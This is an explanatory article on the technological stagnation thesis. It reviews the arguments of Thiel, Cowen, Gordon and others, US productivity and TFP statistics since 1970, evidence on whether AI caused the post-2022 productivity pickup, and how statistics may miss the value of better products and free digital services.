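# The technological stagnation thesis, and whether progress in AI and other fields has been overstated

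## What does the stagnation thesis claim?

The stagnation thesis is the claim that technological progress in the richest countries has been markedly slower since about 1970 than in the century before. Its supporters make an exception for computing. The economist Tyler Cowen, the investor Peter Thiel and the geneticist Jan Vijg published versions of it in 2011, and the economist Robert Gordon asked in a 2012 paper whether American growth was over. Economists and technologists have argued about the thesis ever since, and the rapid advance of artificial intelligence has given them a new reason to do so.

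Much of the idea's appeal comes from comparing everyday life in 1890, 1970 and 2020. In 1890 most American families lit their homes with kerosene, heated them with wood or coal and carried water in by hand. The typical home of 1970 had electric light, hot running water, a flush toilet, a refrigerator, a telephone and a television. A family moving from that home into one of 2020 would find a microwave oven, air conditioning and many screens, but would already know how to use nearly everything else. Crossing the continent took several days by train in 1890, about six hours by jet in 1970 and no less time in 2020.

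Medicine is a harder case for the stagnation thesis. A doctor in 1890 had anaesthetics and antiseptics but no antibiotics or X-ray machine. By 1970 hospitals had both, along with kidney dialysis and open-heart surgery. The next fifty years brought important advances, including body scanners, statins, effective HIV drugs and mRNA vaccines, and people became much less likely to die of a heart attack in middle age. Still, heart disease and cancer were the two leading causes of death in both 1970 and 2020, and no advance between those years matched the earlier decline of infectious disease.

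*Has technological progress stalled*, an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage, describes how the earlier transformation would have looked to imaginary observers in orbit, with the night side of the Earth beginning to twinkle and grey spreading over the brown and green.

None of the thesis's main supporters thinks that progress stopped. In the New York Times interview *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* (2025), Thiel told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had never meant a complete standstill, and that the thesis was "a claim about how the velocity had slowed". Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, argues in his 2021 essay *Technological stagnation*, on the blog The Roots of Progress, that individual inventions such as the pacemaker or a new cancer drug don't settle whether progress has slowed. The thesis compares recent decades with the period from the late 1800s to the mid-1900s,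 which had inventions of its own. Recent progress has been very fast compared with any century before the Industrial Revolution.

### Terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Living standards, measured as output per person, equal labour productivity multiplied by hours worked per person. Output per person can therefore hide a slowdown in productivity growth for decades if people work more. Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, points out that growth in American output per hour slowed sharply from 1972 to 1996, but output per person grew almost as fast as before because women moved into paid work.

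Output per hour can rise without new technology if workers get more machines or more schooling. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over after economists subtract those contributions. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3%, and labour, adjusted for training, by 1%. If capital earns a third of national income and labour the rest, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth (a third of 3) and labour for about 0.7 (two thirds of 1). The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. Economists use it as their closest measure of technological progress, but because it is a leftover, it also includes the effects of better management and measurement errors.

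A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, spreads widely and prompts further inventions. The frontier is the most advanced technology in use anywhere, and the stagnation thesis is about progress there. A country behind the frontier can grow very fast by installing power grids and factories that richer countries already have, and Gordon says emerging markets have plenty of room for this catch-up growth. China's boom is therefore not evidence against the thesis.

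### Five claims that travel together

People who say that technology has stagnated usually mean several things at once. The table lists five of these claims, the evidence that would test each one, and the writers most closely associated with it.

| Claim | What would test it | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth slowed | Whether output per hour and TFP at the frontier rose more slowly after about 1970, and whether statisticians now miss more progress than they used to | Gordon, Cowen |
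| Progress narrowed to computing | Records of speed, cost, yield or survival in transport, energy, farming and medicine, before and after 1970 | Thiel, Crawford, Gordon |
| Research yields less per researcher | Whether the same rate of improvement takes ever more researchers | Thiel, Cowen |
| Regulation and risk aversion are a main cause | Whether comparable fields, countries or periods with lighter rules advanced faster | Thiel, Vijg |
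| The coming decades will be slow too | Productivity growth from here on, and meanwhile the record of earlier forecasts | Gordon |

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. If each researcher achieves half as much as before but there are twice as many researchers, technology improves at the same pace. Growth in output per hour can fall because schooling has levelled off, even if inventors are producing as much as ever. A slowdown that began in 1970 may end in 2030. And regulators could be to blame for the state of nuclear power without being to blame for the state of cancer research.

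### The supporters

Thiel has been making the argument in talks and essays since about 2008, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel’s contrarian strategy* (2014). His venture firm, Founders Fund, turned it into a slogan about wanting flying cars and getting 140 characters, then the maximum length of a Twitter message. Thiel set out the argument in his essay *The End of the Future* (2011). He begins by admitting that nobody can weigh progress in nanotechnology against progress in cryptography and hundreds of other specialised fields, so he turns to things that anyone can measure. Travel speeds rose for centuries, from sailing ships to railways to jets, then fell when airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003.

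Thiel also used income to gauge technological progress. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* quotes his reasoning that technological progress ought to make people richer, so if they have hardly grown richer, perhaps technology has hardly progressed. He allowed that other factors might offset this link, which weakens his argument considerably. Incomes also depend on hours worked, schooling and who gets the gains, so slow income growth alone is weak evidence about invention.

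Thiel has been more scornful of computing than most. *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* records his remark, in a debate with the investor Marc Andreessen, that an iPhone has as much computing power as the Apollo missions had and people use it to throw angry birds at pigs.

Peter Thiel gives his fullest recent statement of the thesis in the Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026). He says universities now produce around 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so even if science were advancing as fast as it did then, the average scientist would be 99% less productive. He distinguishes a "nature" explanation, that people have already made the easy discoveries, from a "nurture" one, that the culture grew risk-averse and regulators grew powerful. He leans towards the second, which he considers more optimistic because a society can change its culture.

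In *The Great Stagnation*, a short e-book published in January 2011, Tyler Cowen argued that American growth had depended on "low-hanging fruit": free land, a burst of invention between about 1880 and 1940, and bright children who had not yet been sent to school. He thought the country had used up most of this by the 1970s. Apart from the internet, he wrote, life in material terms "isn't so different from what it was in 1953" (quoted in Jason Crawford's later survey for The Roots of Progress). But Cowen never thought the stagnation was permanent. He wrote in the subtitle that America would "(Eventually) Feel Better", and at about that time he predicted that the stagnation would end within twenty years.

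Gordon, of Northwestern University, made the fullest statistical case, which he later expanded into the book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He estimates that labour productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly since 1972 than in the eight decades before. He attributes the difference to the narrower reach of digital inventions, which mainly changed entertainment, communications and how people handle information, whereas the inventions of 1870 to 1900 changed almost every part of life.

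Gordon is also the supporter most committed to a forecast of slow growth. Readers have often missed that he assumes invention will continue at the pace of the previous forty years. He expects most people's incomes to grow slowly because of an ageing population, a plateau in education, rising inequality and government debt. He also has doubts about the inventions that optimists expect, such as driverless cars and small robots. When critics object that nobody can foresee inventions, he offers five examples, dated between 1863 and 1949, of people who foresaw many of the important ones 50 to 100 years ahead. But he picked those five knowing how things turned out. Crawford's essay lists predictions that failed: the atomic age that people expected in the 1950s, and the space industry and mass supersonic travel that were supposed to follow Apollo and Concorde. These failures support the case that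 progress slowed, but they are also a reason to doubt fifty-year forecasts, including pessimistic ones.

Vijg's less well-known *The American Technological Challenge* (2011) argues that rich, settled societies come to prefer safety to novelty, and compares the modern United States with imperial Rome and Song China.

Crawford is the most useful of the group for a doubtful reader because he began as a doubter himself. He disliked the investor Eric Weinstein's popular test, which is to take the screens out of a room and ask how you would know it was not 1973. Crawford objected that progress might be going on in factories and oil rigs, where a layman would not see it. Worse, the test excludes the one field that is advancing. Inventors move on as technologies mature, so a critic at any date could exclude the liveliest field and find stagnation in the rest.

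Drawing up a timeline changed his mind. Between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s, manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, medicine and communications all went through a revolution. By his count, only information and communications have had one since 1970, though computers have indirectly affected the other fields. The world went "from five simultaneous technology revolutions to one". This answers the objection about screens, because several fields would still have been in revolution in 1920 even without the most active one. He acknowledges that the count is rough, and it depends on what qualifies as a revolution. He excludes container shipping and genetic engineering, the two closest candidates, but another historian might include them. In 2021 he also feared that computing was about to level off, which would have reduced the count to zero, but AI has since dispelled that fear.

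### The opponents

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who debated Gordon in public and published *The Second Machine Age* in 2014, hold that digital technology was only then starting to have large effects. They also hold that firms need years to reorganise around a general-purpose technology before productivity rises. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, Gordon's colleague at Northwestern and a winner of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, expects faster progress because scientists keep getting better instruments, including computers, and better instruments have led to new discoveries since the telescope. José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, reviewed the performance records of individual technologies and found steady improvement in many that had supposedly stalled.

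*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) answers Thiel more directly, objecting to his treatment of the internet and AI as mere "bits". It argues that small advances recombine and, over time, add up to large changes in the physical economy too. The essay still accepts much of his complaint about rigid institutions, and it blames misaligned institutions and incentives more than a shortage of ideas.

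### What AI has done to their positions

Cowen has changed his view the most. He later wrote a piece titled *Is the Great Stagnation Over?*, and by the end of 2020, as the mRNA vaccines arrived, he was writing that the stagnation might soon end. In April 2025 he judged that OpenAI's o3 model was already artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. But in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that January, he had guessed that AI would add only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, because people and institutions would be slow to use it.

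In 2021 Gordon bet Brynjolfsson a small sum that American productivity growth outside farming would average no more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029.

Thiel's view has shifted gradually. In the June 2025 interview he still broadly believed the thesis, and he provisionally ranked AI with the internet of the late 1990s: more than a "nothing burger", less than a total transformation of society, and worth perhaps an extra 1% of GDP growth a year for ten to fifteen years. He was not sure that this would end the stagnation. But if the extra percentage point came from higher output per hour, it would offset all of Gordon's 0.8-point slowdown for as long as it lasted. Thiel's doubt makes more sense as a concern that progress is too narrow. He told Douthat that he would also like trips to Mars and cures for dementia, and that it was unhealthy for AI to be "the only thing we have".

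By December 2025, in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), Thiel was listing "maybe now AI" among the exceptions to the slowdown. He expected AI to replace human labour more than complement it, and thought a society with no other source of growth would be mad to refuse it. The clearest sign of a change came in a September 2026 interview with Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer. According to a published summary, *The AI Crisis, Europe’s Decline & the Battle for America*, Thiel said he had changed his mind about stagnation "to some extent". He still held that progress in the physical world had slowed since the 1970s, but people were now debating whether AI was advancing too quickly.

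In lectures in Nashville that autumn, Thiel treated the regulation of AI as a step towards centralised world control, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow down deliberately so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had publicly supported the call. Thiel opposes any pause, and the headline of *Peter Thiel lehnt jede KI-Pause ab* (Seyfferth, 2026) quotes him as saying that we must press the accelerator as hard as we can.

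## Has productivity growth slowed, and has it recovered?

Few economists dispute that output per hour in the United States has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the eighty years before. Growth sped up between 1996 and 2004, slowed again, and then rose after the pandemic to roughly its postwar average. Economists disagree about how much of the slowdown came from weaker technology and whether AI has contributed to the recovery.

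### How growth accounting works

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the official American figures, splits annual growth in output per hour into contributions from capital, skill and total factor productivity (TFP).

Growth in total output is the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income, plus TFP growth. Taking the growth of hours away from both sides leaves a formula for output per hour, in which labour contributes only through skill:

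*growth in output per hour = (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth in skill) + TFP growth*

Income shares are used as the weights because, in a competitive market, a firm hires workers and buys machines until the last one adds output worth just what it costs, so what firms pay for an input is a fair guide to how much it adds to output.

Output per hour in private business outside farming rose by 2.2% in 2025. Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*, an article on the BLS figures, attributes 0.9 percentage points of this to capital, 0.4 to skill and 0.8 to TFP, which is the growth left over after capital and skill are counted (the parts don't sum to 2.2 because of rounding). Capital earns somewhat under half of income, so its 0.9-point contribution means that capital per hour grew by roughly 2%. To measure the contribution of skill,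 statisticians group working hours by characteristics such as education and weight each group by its pay, so a shift from school-leavers to graduates counts as an increase in labour.

That remainder also rises and falls with the business cycle. If orders jump and a factory runs its machines for sixteen hours a day instead of eight, output rises but recorded capital doesn't, because statisticians count the machines but not how long they run. The difference shows up as higher TFP, even though technology hasn't improved. The same happens when staff work harder within their paid hours, and the error reverses in a slump. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) therefore includes a second series, utilization-adjusted TFP, which removes an estimate of these effects. It measures technology better than plain TFP, though the bank acknowledges that the quarterly version leaves out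 other corrections, such as one for imperfect competition.

### The slowdown after 1972

Gordon combined official statistics with older estimates to calculate output per hour for the whole American economy back to 1891. It grew by 2.36% a year from 1891 to 1972 and by 1.59% a year from 1972 to 2013. After 40 years, output per hour would be about 35% higher at the earlier rate than at the later one.

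Productivity growth sped up temporarily during the slow period. It was 1.38% a year from 1972 to 1996, rose to 2.54% until 2004, while firms were taking up email, the web and online shopping, and then fell to 1.33% until 2013. Gordon rejects the 2008 recession as an explanation for the last figure because he finds that productivity stopped moving regularly with the business cycle in the mid-1980s. He adds that smartphones, tablets and big data arrived between 2004 and 2013 without visibly affecting growth.

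How much growth appears to have slowed depends on the starting date, though. In his 2016 book, Gordon found growth of about 1.5% a year in 1890–1920, 2.8% in 1920–1970 and 1.6% afterwards. Growth since 1970 has therefore been slow compared with the previous fifty years, but similar to growth in 1890–1920, when electric light and the car were new. These figures are better evidence of a slowdown from an exceptional half-century than of one from the whole century before 1970. They also offer some support for the view that AI will take decades to raise growth, since electricity and the petrol engine did.

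Gordon's book also attributes most of the slowdown to TFP, which grew by about 1.9% a year in 1920–1970 and about 0.6% in 1970–1994. A shortage of investment can't explain the drop in TFP growth, and slower technological progress is an obvious likely cause.

Gordon's own explanation is that the great inventions of 1870 to 1900 were one-off. Only once can builders connect a house to running water or a country replace its horses with motor vehicles. These inventions and their offshoots kept raising productivity until about 1972, when most of the gains were complete, and computers then changed a narrower range of activities. The timing fits this explanation but would also fit others, so the argument needs independent evidence that the later inventions were less useful. His best evidence is the boom of 1996–2004, which lasted only eight years even though computers kept getting faster.

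Gordon's well-known headwinds are part of his forecast more than of this explanation. Of the four, only education directly affects output per hour. He forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.3% a year over the 25 to 40 years after 2007. He then subtracted 0.4 percentage points because an ageing population works fewer hours per head, 0.5 because the richest 1% would take a growing share of income, and 0.2 for higher taxes or lower benefits. That left the other 99% with disposable income growth of 0.2% a year, the figure that caused most of the uproar. These subtractions account for more than half of the gap between 0.2% and the 2% Americans were used to, so a reader can accept the forecast without believing that invention is faltering.

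In his 2020 book *Fully Grown*, University of Houston economist Dietrich Vollrath examines why growth in US output per person slowed sharply after 2000. He estimates that well over half of the slowdown came from slower growth in human capital, meaning the number of workers relative to the population and their schooling and experience. Americans had smaller families, the baby boomers began to retire, and average schooling rose more slowly. A smaller part came from the shift in spending from goods to services, where output per hour tends to rise slowly. Vollrath considers these changes a sign of success, because people chose smaller families and had become rich enough to spend more on services.

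Vollrath's account is persuasive for the period it covers, but it doesn't replace Gordon's. Ageing mostly reduces the hours people work, which lowers output per person without lowering output per hour. And a retirement wave after 2000 can't have caused a slowdown that began in 1972, when the baby boomers were entering the workforce. Vollrath's figures still count against Thiel's argument from incomes.

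### Other rich countries

The United States is a good proxy for the frontier because it leads in output per hour, according to the comparison that Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) use. Productivity growth slowed even more in Western Europe and Japan after 1973, partly because they had spent the postwar decades adopting American methods and had less left to copy.

The second slowdown, from the mid-2000s, is more informative because most of Western Europe had finished catching up by then. University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson notes in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, that productivity growth slowed in most economies at about that time. In Britain, growth in output per hour fell from about 2% a year before the 2008 financial crisis to about 0.5% after it. Since so many countries slowed together, causes specific to the United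 States are unlikely to explain much. Slower progress in frontier technology would have affected all of these countries, but so would the financial crisis.

### The pickup since 2023

*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026), by the San Francisco Fed economist Huiyu Li, provides the clearest comparison of recent growth with earlier periods. The table uses its figures, which cover only the business sector. TFP is adjusted for utilization, and the last column is the difference between the other two. The figures are higher than Gordon's partly because he included government, where statisticians have trouble measuring any productivity growth.

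| Period | Output per hour, % a year | TFP, % a year | Capital, skill and utilization, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Annual growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point since 2022, but only 0.2 points of that increase came from total factor productivity (TFP), the component economists associate with better technology. In the boom of 1996–2004, TFP accounted for well over half of the growth in output per hour.

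BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in business outside farming grew by 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026. That is faster than the 1.5% of 2007–2019 and equal to the average since 1947. But that average includes the slow decades, and growth is still below the rate of about 2.8% between 1947 and 1973. Manufacturing productivity has not recovered. Output per hour in factories was almost exactly the same in mid-2026 as in 2017.

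Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the first official estimate of growth in output per hour for that quarter, an annual rate of 3.6%. The final figure may be higher, because government statisticians have since raised their estimate of GDP growth for the quarter by 0.9 points, to 4.2%, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026). But a single quarter means little, since the annual rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8% two quarters later. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the strong quarter did not change the trend. Revisions can be large even for full years. Marketplace (2025) reported growth of 2.7% for 2024, and the official figure is now 3.0%.

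The San Francisco Fed's estimate is the most discouraging. Plain TFP rose by 1.1% over the year to mid-2026, but the bank estimates that firms worked their people and machines about 1.5% harder, so utilization-adjusted TFP fell by 0.42%. Taken literally, this would mean that American businesses' technology got worse, which is hard to believe. The quarterly figures are also hard to believe, with an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 and -2.19% in the second quarter of 2026. Nobody can observe effort directly, and any error in estimating it becomes an error in the adjusted series. A year is also too short to judge by, and this one ended before the strong third quarter of 2026. Li's average of 0.7% over three and a half years is better evidence, and it is barely above the rate for 2005–2022.

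Hours worked may also be undercounted. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* raises the possibility that official benchmarks miss unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If so, total hours worked in the US are higher than the statistics show, and output per hour is lower than reported.

### Is AI the cause?

The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the pickup. Syverson dates the start of faster growth to mid-2022, after the swings of the pandemic had passed, and it has run at about 2.2% a year since then. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until that November, and AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Syverson points instead to the unusually high rates at which Americans were switching jobs and starting businesses around that time. He says AI may have begun to contribute later, and thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the fast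 growth lasts.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board (2026) also judge that the pickup mostly predates current AI and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so it is hard to imagine a large effect yet. The economists do expect AI to have large and persistent effects on productivity eventually.

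If AI is raising productivity, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. Syverson compared the share of firms in each sector that had adopted AI with the change in that sector's contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025. Sectors with more AI tended to speed up more, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Retail was the main exception, as it used little AI but sped up a lot. Excluding it more than doubles the correlation and makes chance a much less likely explanation.

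Syverson is right to admit that dropping retail puts him on "thin statistical ice", because with so few sectors, leaving out the least convenient one will often produce a pattern. Li's comparison is less encouraging for AI. Of the four sectors with the highest adoption, professional services increased its contribution to growth more than other industries did, but information, finance and education did not speed up.

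Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers the most developed rival explanation. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that firms are shedding workers they didn't need. Many kept staff through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound. As they stopped replacing people who left, output per hour rose without any new technology. Luck finds that since 2022 output has grown at about the same pace as in 2013–2019, while labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly.

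Luck then tested the idea by industry. The industries that kept the most surplus workers through 2021 slowed the growth of hours worked the most afterwards. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries slowed their hours growth or which saw productivity accelerate. One of the six used records of about two million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When Luck put surplus labour and AI exposure into the same regression, only surplus labour predicted the slowdown in hours growth.

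This is good evidence about the first two years of the pickup but weak evidence about 2026, because the detailed industry figures stop in 2024 and AI models have improved enormously since then. Luck overstates the contrast between the 1990s, when hours were rising, and the present, when he says they are falling. In the BLS figures for business outside farming, hours were nearly flat, falling 0.1% in 2024 and rising 0.4% in 2025.

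Future data can test his explanation. A firm can let go of its surplus workers only once, so if this caused the recent gains, growth in output per hour should soon fall back towards its earlier rate. Each further year above 2% makes the explanation less likely. The answer also matters for the federal budget. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the forecasts that Congress uses, now assumes that AI will raise future output per worker, and Luck estimates that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if the recent gains prove temporary.

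AI's defenders can fairly argue that AI could be raising labour productivity even while TFP barely moves. When a company buys AI software or a data centre, growth accounting attributes any resulting rise in output per hour to capital, up to the investment's normal return. Analysts at Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, read the 2025 figures this way: TFP growth slowed from 1.5% to 0.8%, while capital spending, including on AI, accounted for more of the growth in output per hour. But capital per hour also rises when hours stop growing, as they have, so not all of capital's contribution reflects new investment. Growth from an investment boom may also end with the boom, and RAND researchers warn that a temporary surge in capital spending can give a misleading picture of an economy's long-term prospects.

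The more hopeful argument is that the productivity boom of the 1990s looked no better at this stage. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long spells of fast and slow productivity growth. Using data up to the end of 2025, Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster estimate a 57% chance that a fast spell has begun based on output per hour, but only a 21% chance based on utilization-adjusted TFP. They then ran the model on data ending in 1997, when the earlier boom was already under way, and got similarly mixed results. Weak TFP therefore doesn't rule out the start of an AI boom, but it doesn't support one either, and utilization-adjusted TFP has fallen since they made their estimate. Luck also points out that total output grew by about 5% a year from 1995 to 2000, well above its usual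 3%, whereas output growth today is unremarkable.

On this evidence, AI probably played little part in the pickup before 2025. It is still unclear how much AI contributed to productivity growth in 2025 and 2026, partly because statistics can understate productivity while firms are reorganising around a new technology. Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, the effect so far would be modest. Syverson calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.5% to 2.2% a year and stayed there, GDP per person after a decade would be 7% higher than without the increase. Earlier general-purpose technologies had at least as large an effect.

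### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that growth in output per hour will average more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s. Brynjolfsson's co-author McAfee gives both men's reasons in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, on his blog geekway. Gordon noted that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson replied that AI affects almost every industry and speeds up discovery. Early in 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

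Brynjolfsson could easily win the bet without being right about AI, because 1.8% is below the postwar average. McAfee also quotes a colleague, the economist Daniel Rock, who expects Brynjolfsson to win but thinks any effect of AI on today's productivity figures comes from the machine learning of the 2010s. Rock thinks generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, is still too new to have affected them.

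So far Brynjolfsson is ahead. Official productivity growth averaged 2.1% a year from the last quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, and adding the first estimate for the third quarter raises the average to roughly 2.2%. For Gordon to win, growth would have to average less than about 1% a year from late 2026 to the end of 2029, which is slower than in the 2010s. A deep recession or large downward revisions could still let him win. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* shows a 66% chance that Brynjolfsson wins, based on only 14 forecasters. That looks low, given that more than six and a half of the ten years have already been counted.

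## Do the statistics miss technological progress?

Statisticians undercount some kinds of output, which makes productivity growth look slower than it is. They miss part of the improvement in the goods people buy and most of the value of free digital services. When a firm pays staff to reorganise its work, statisticians record the cost but don't count the result as output.

Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has grown. Suppose output per hour truly grows by 3% a year and statisticians always miss half a point of that. They will report 2.5% every year, which is too low but shows no slowdown. For reported growth to fall to 1.5% while true growth stays the same, the error has to rise to one and a half points. In Gordon's figures, growth fell by about 0.8 points after 1972, so mismeasurement explains the whole drop only if statisticians have missed about 0.8 points a year more since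 then than they did before.

### Better products

To estimate growth in output, statisticians take the growth in spending and subtract the rise in prices. This understates growth when they miss improvements in products. Suppose a shop sells 100 laptops a year at $1,000 each, and this year's model is 10% better than last year's. Customers are getting 10% more computer for the same money, so output has risen by 10%. A statistician who treats the two models as identical will record no growth.

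Statistical agencies know about the problem and adjust many prices for quality, with mixed success. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) points out that the official price index for business PCs implied no improvement in the machines between 2010 and 2014, which is absurd. The paper replaces the official prices of computers and communications equipment with prices from detailed research, and makes rougher corrections for software and specialised electronics. It also counts business spending on things such as training and branding as investment. The table shows the effect of these changes on growth in output per hour in the business sector.

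| Period | Published, % a year | Added by corrections, points | Corrected, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1995 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.26 | 0.49 | 3.75 |
| 2004–2014 | 1.44 | 0.18 | 1.62 |

The corrections raise growth in every period, but most in the boom years, so they make the slowdown after 2004 bigger. This is mainly because production of computers and communications equipment moved abroad, falling from 2.9% of American business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% by 2014. A mistake about the price of an imported computer has little effect on measured American output. Further allowances for e-commerce, faster internet connections, globalisation and fracking reduce the slowdown, but it remains slightly larger than in the official statistics.

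This work is weakest on software, where good price research is scarce. To see how much that could matter, Byrne and colleagues assumed that after 2004, but not before, software prices had fallen 5% a year faster than recorded. That added just 0.1 percentage points to growth in output per hour.

A different error arises when a new firm's product drives an old one off the market. Statisticians can't easily compare the two, so they usually assume that the price changed in line with the prices of surviving products. But the newcomer probably won because it was better or cheaper. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, estimated how much growth this assumption hides. (Philippe Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize with Mokyr.)

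"Missing Growth from Creative Destruction" illustrates how statistics can miss growth with an economy in which 80% of products don't change and rise in price by 4%. Another 10% are products that their own makers improve, and for the last 10%, a rival brings out a better version. Quality-adjusted prices fall by 6% in both of these groups, so true inflation is 2%. Statisticians who ignore the last group get 2.9%. If total spending grows by 4%, real growth is 2%, but they report only 1.1%.

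Nobody can observe these hidden price falls directly, so Aghion and colleagues inferred them from market shares. They reasoned that if new shops and factories keep taking business from old ones, the new ones must offer customers something better. They used employment records for private nonfarm businesses to measure market share, and estimated that statisticians missed 0.52 percentage points of growth a year in 1983–1995, 0.48 in 1996–2005 and 0.65 in 2006–2013. Over 60% of the missing growth came from hotels, restaurants and shops, perhaps because large chains were opening branches across the country.

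An error of half a point a year is large, but it hardly changed. Between the last two periods, measured TFP growth fell by 1.7 points and the error rose by 0.17, so the increase in the error accounts for a tenth of the fall. However, the method has a serious gap because it assumes zero missing growth in health care. The estimates it relies on imply that patients regard one provider as a perfect substitute for another. So the results don't rule out the possibility that statisticians overlook improvements in medicine.

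### Free digital services

Economists value output at its market price, so a free service adds almost nothing to GDP beyond the advertising it carries. Sometimes a free product even lowers GDP. In *GDP-B*, a conference talk, Brynjolfsson (2025) gives the example of photography. People took about 80 billion photos in 2000, at around 50 cents each, and 1.6 trillion in 2021, at almost no cost. Over the same years, sales of film and cameras collapsed, so recorded output from photography shrank.

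For free services to explain the productivity slowdown, their unmeasured value would have to match the output lost to it. Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that American output would have been at least $3 trillion a year higher if productivity had kept growing after 2004 as fast as in 1995–2004. In a 2016 draft, which gives the full workings, Syverson put the gap at $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per American. Each person would therefore have to have received $8,400 more in unrecorded benefits in 2015 than in 2004.

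Syverson then looked for signs of a benefit that large, and four tests went against it:

- Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 rich countries, and it slowed no more in countries with widespread broadband or large digital industries.
- The highest estimate of what the internet was worth to its users, which priced all their leisure time at the average wage after tax, implied a gain of $842 billion since 2004. That is less than a third of the gap. Most other estimates were below $100 billion.
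- To fill the gap, the true output of digital industries would have had to grow almost fivefold in 11 years. Recorded output grew by 64%.
- If firms were paying people to make things they then gave away, wages would show up in national income without matching sales in GDP. National income did exceed GDP, but from 1998, when productivity was booming, and the excess came from profits.

Syverson says that none of these tests is decisive alone. The second has weakened the most, because economists have since found higher values for digital services by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give them up.

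The most careful of these experiments concerned Facebook. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value*, Brynjolfsson's team offered 2,885 people between $1 and $1,000 to stay off the site for a month. One in 200 participants had to follow through and was monitored, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The typical user wanted about $42 to give up the site for the month. Counting this benefit would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth between 2003 and 2017, which is large for one website but would account for only a small part of the slowdown.

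For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026 users wanted $124.50 on average, but half would have accepted about $11 or less, so a minority of users accounts for most of the value. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page of the same name, which updates the estimate, shows the total rising from $116 billion in July 2025 to $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the latest growth came from new users.

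These answers are less reliable than those about Facebook because nobody had to give up AI. The total could be too low, since 12% of users refused even $500 and the calculation values their access at no more than that. Some of it may also already be counted in GDP through employers' output, because almost half of the users use AI for work. Taken at face value, the rise of $67 billion in a year is about 0.2% of American GDP. Adding 0.2 points to annual growth would be a sizeable correction if it continued for years, but the gain is too recent to help explain a slowdown that began in the 1970s.

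Brynjolfsson's largest figure is a better challenge to Syverson. In preliminary surveys, people valued 24 categories of digital goods at a total of $900 a month per person, or $10,800 a year, which is more than Syverson's $8,400. But the total includes email, web search and online shopping, which many people already had in 2004. Each category was also valued as if people could still use all the others.

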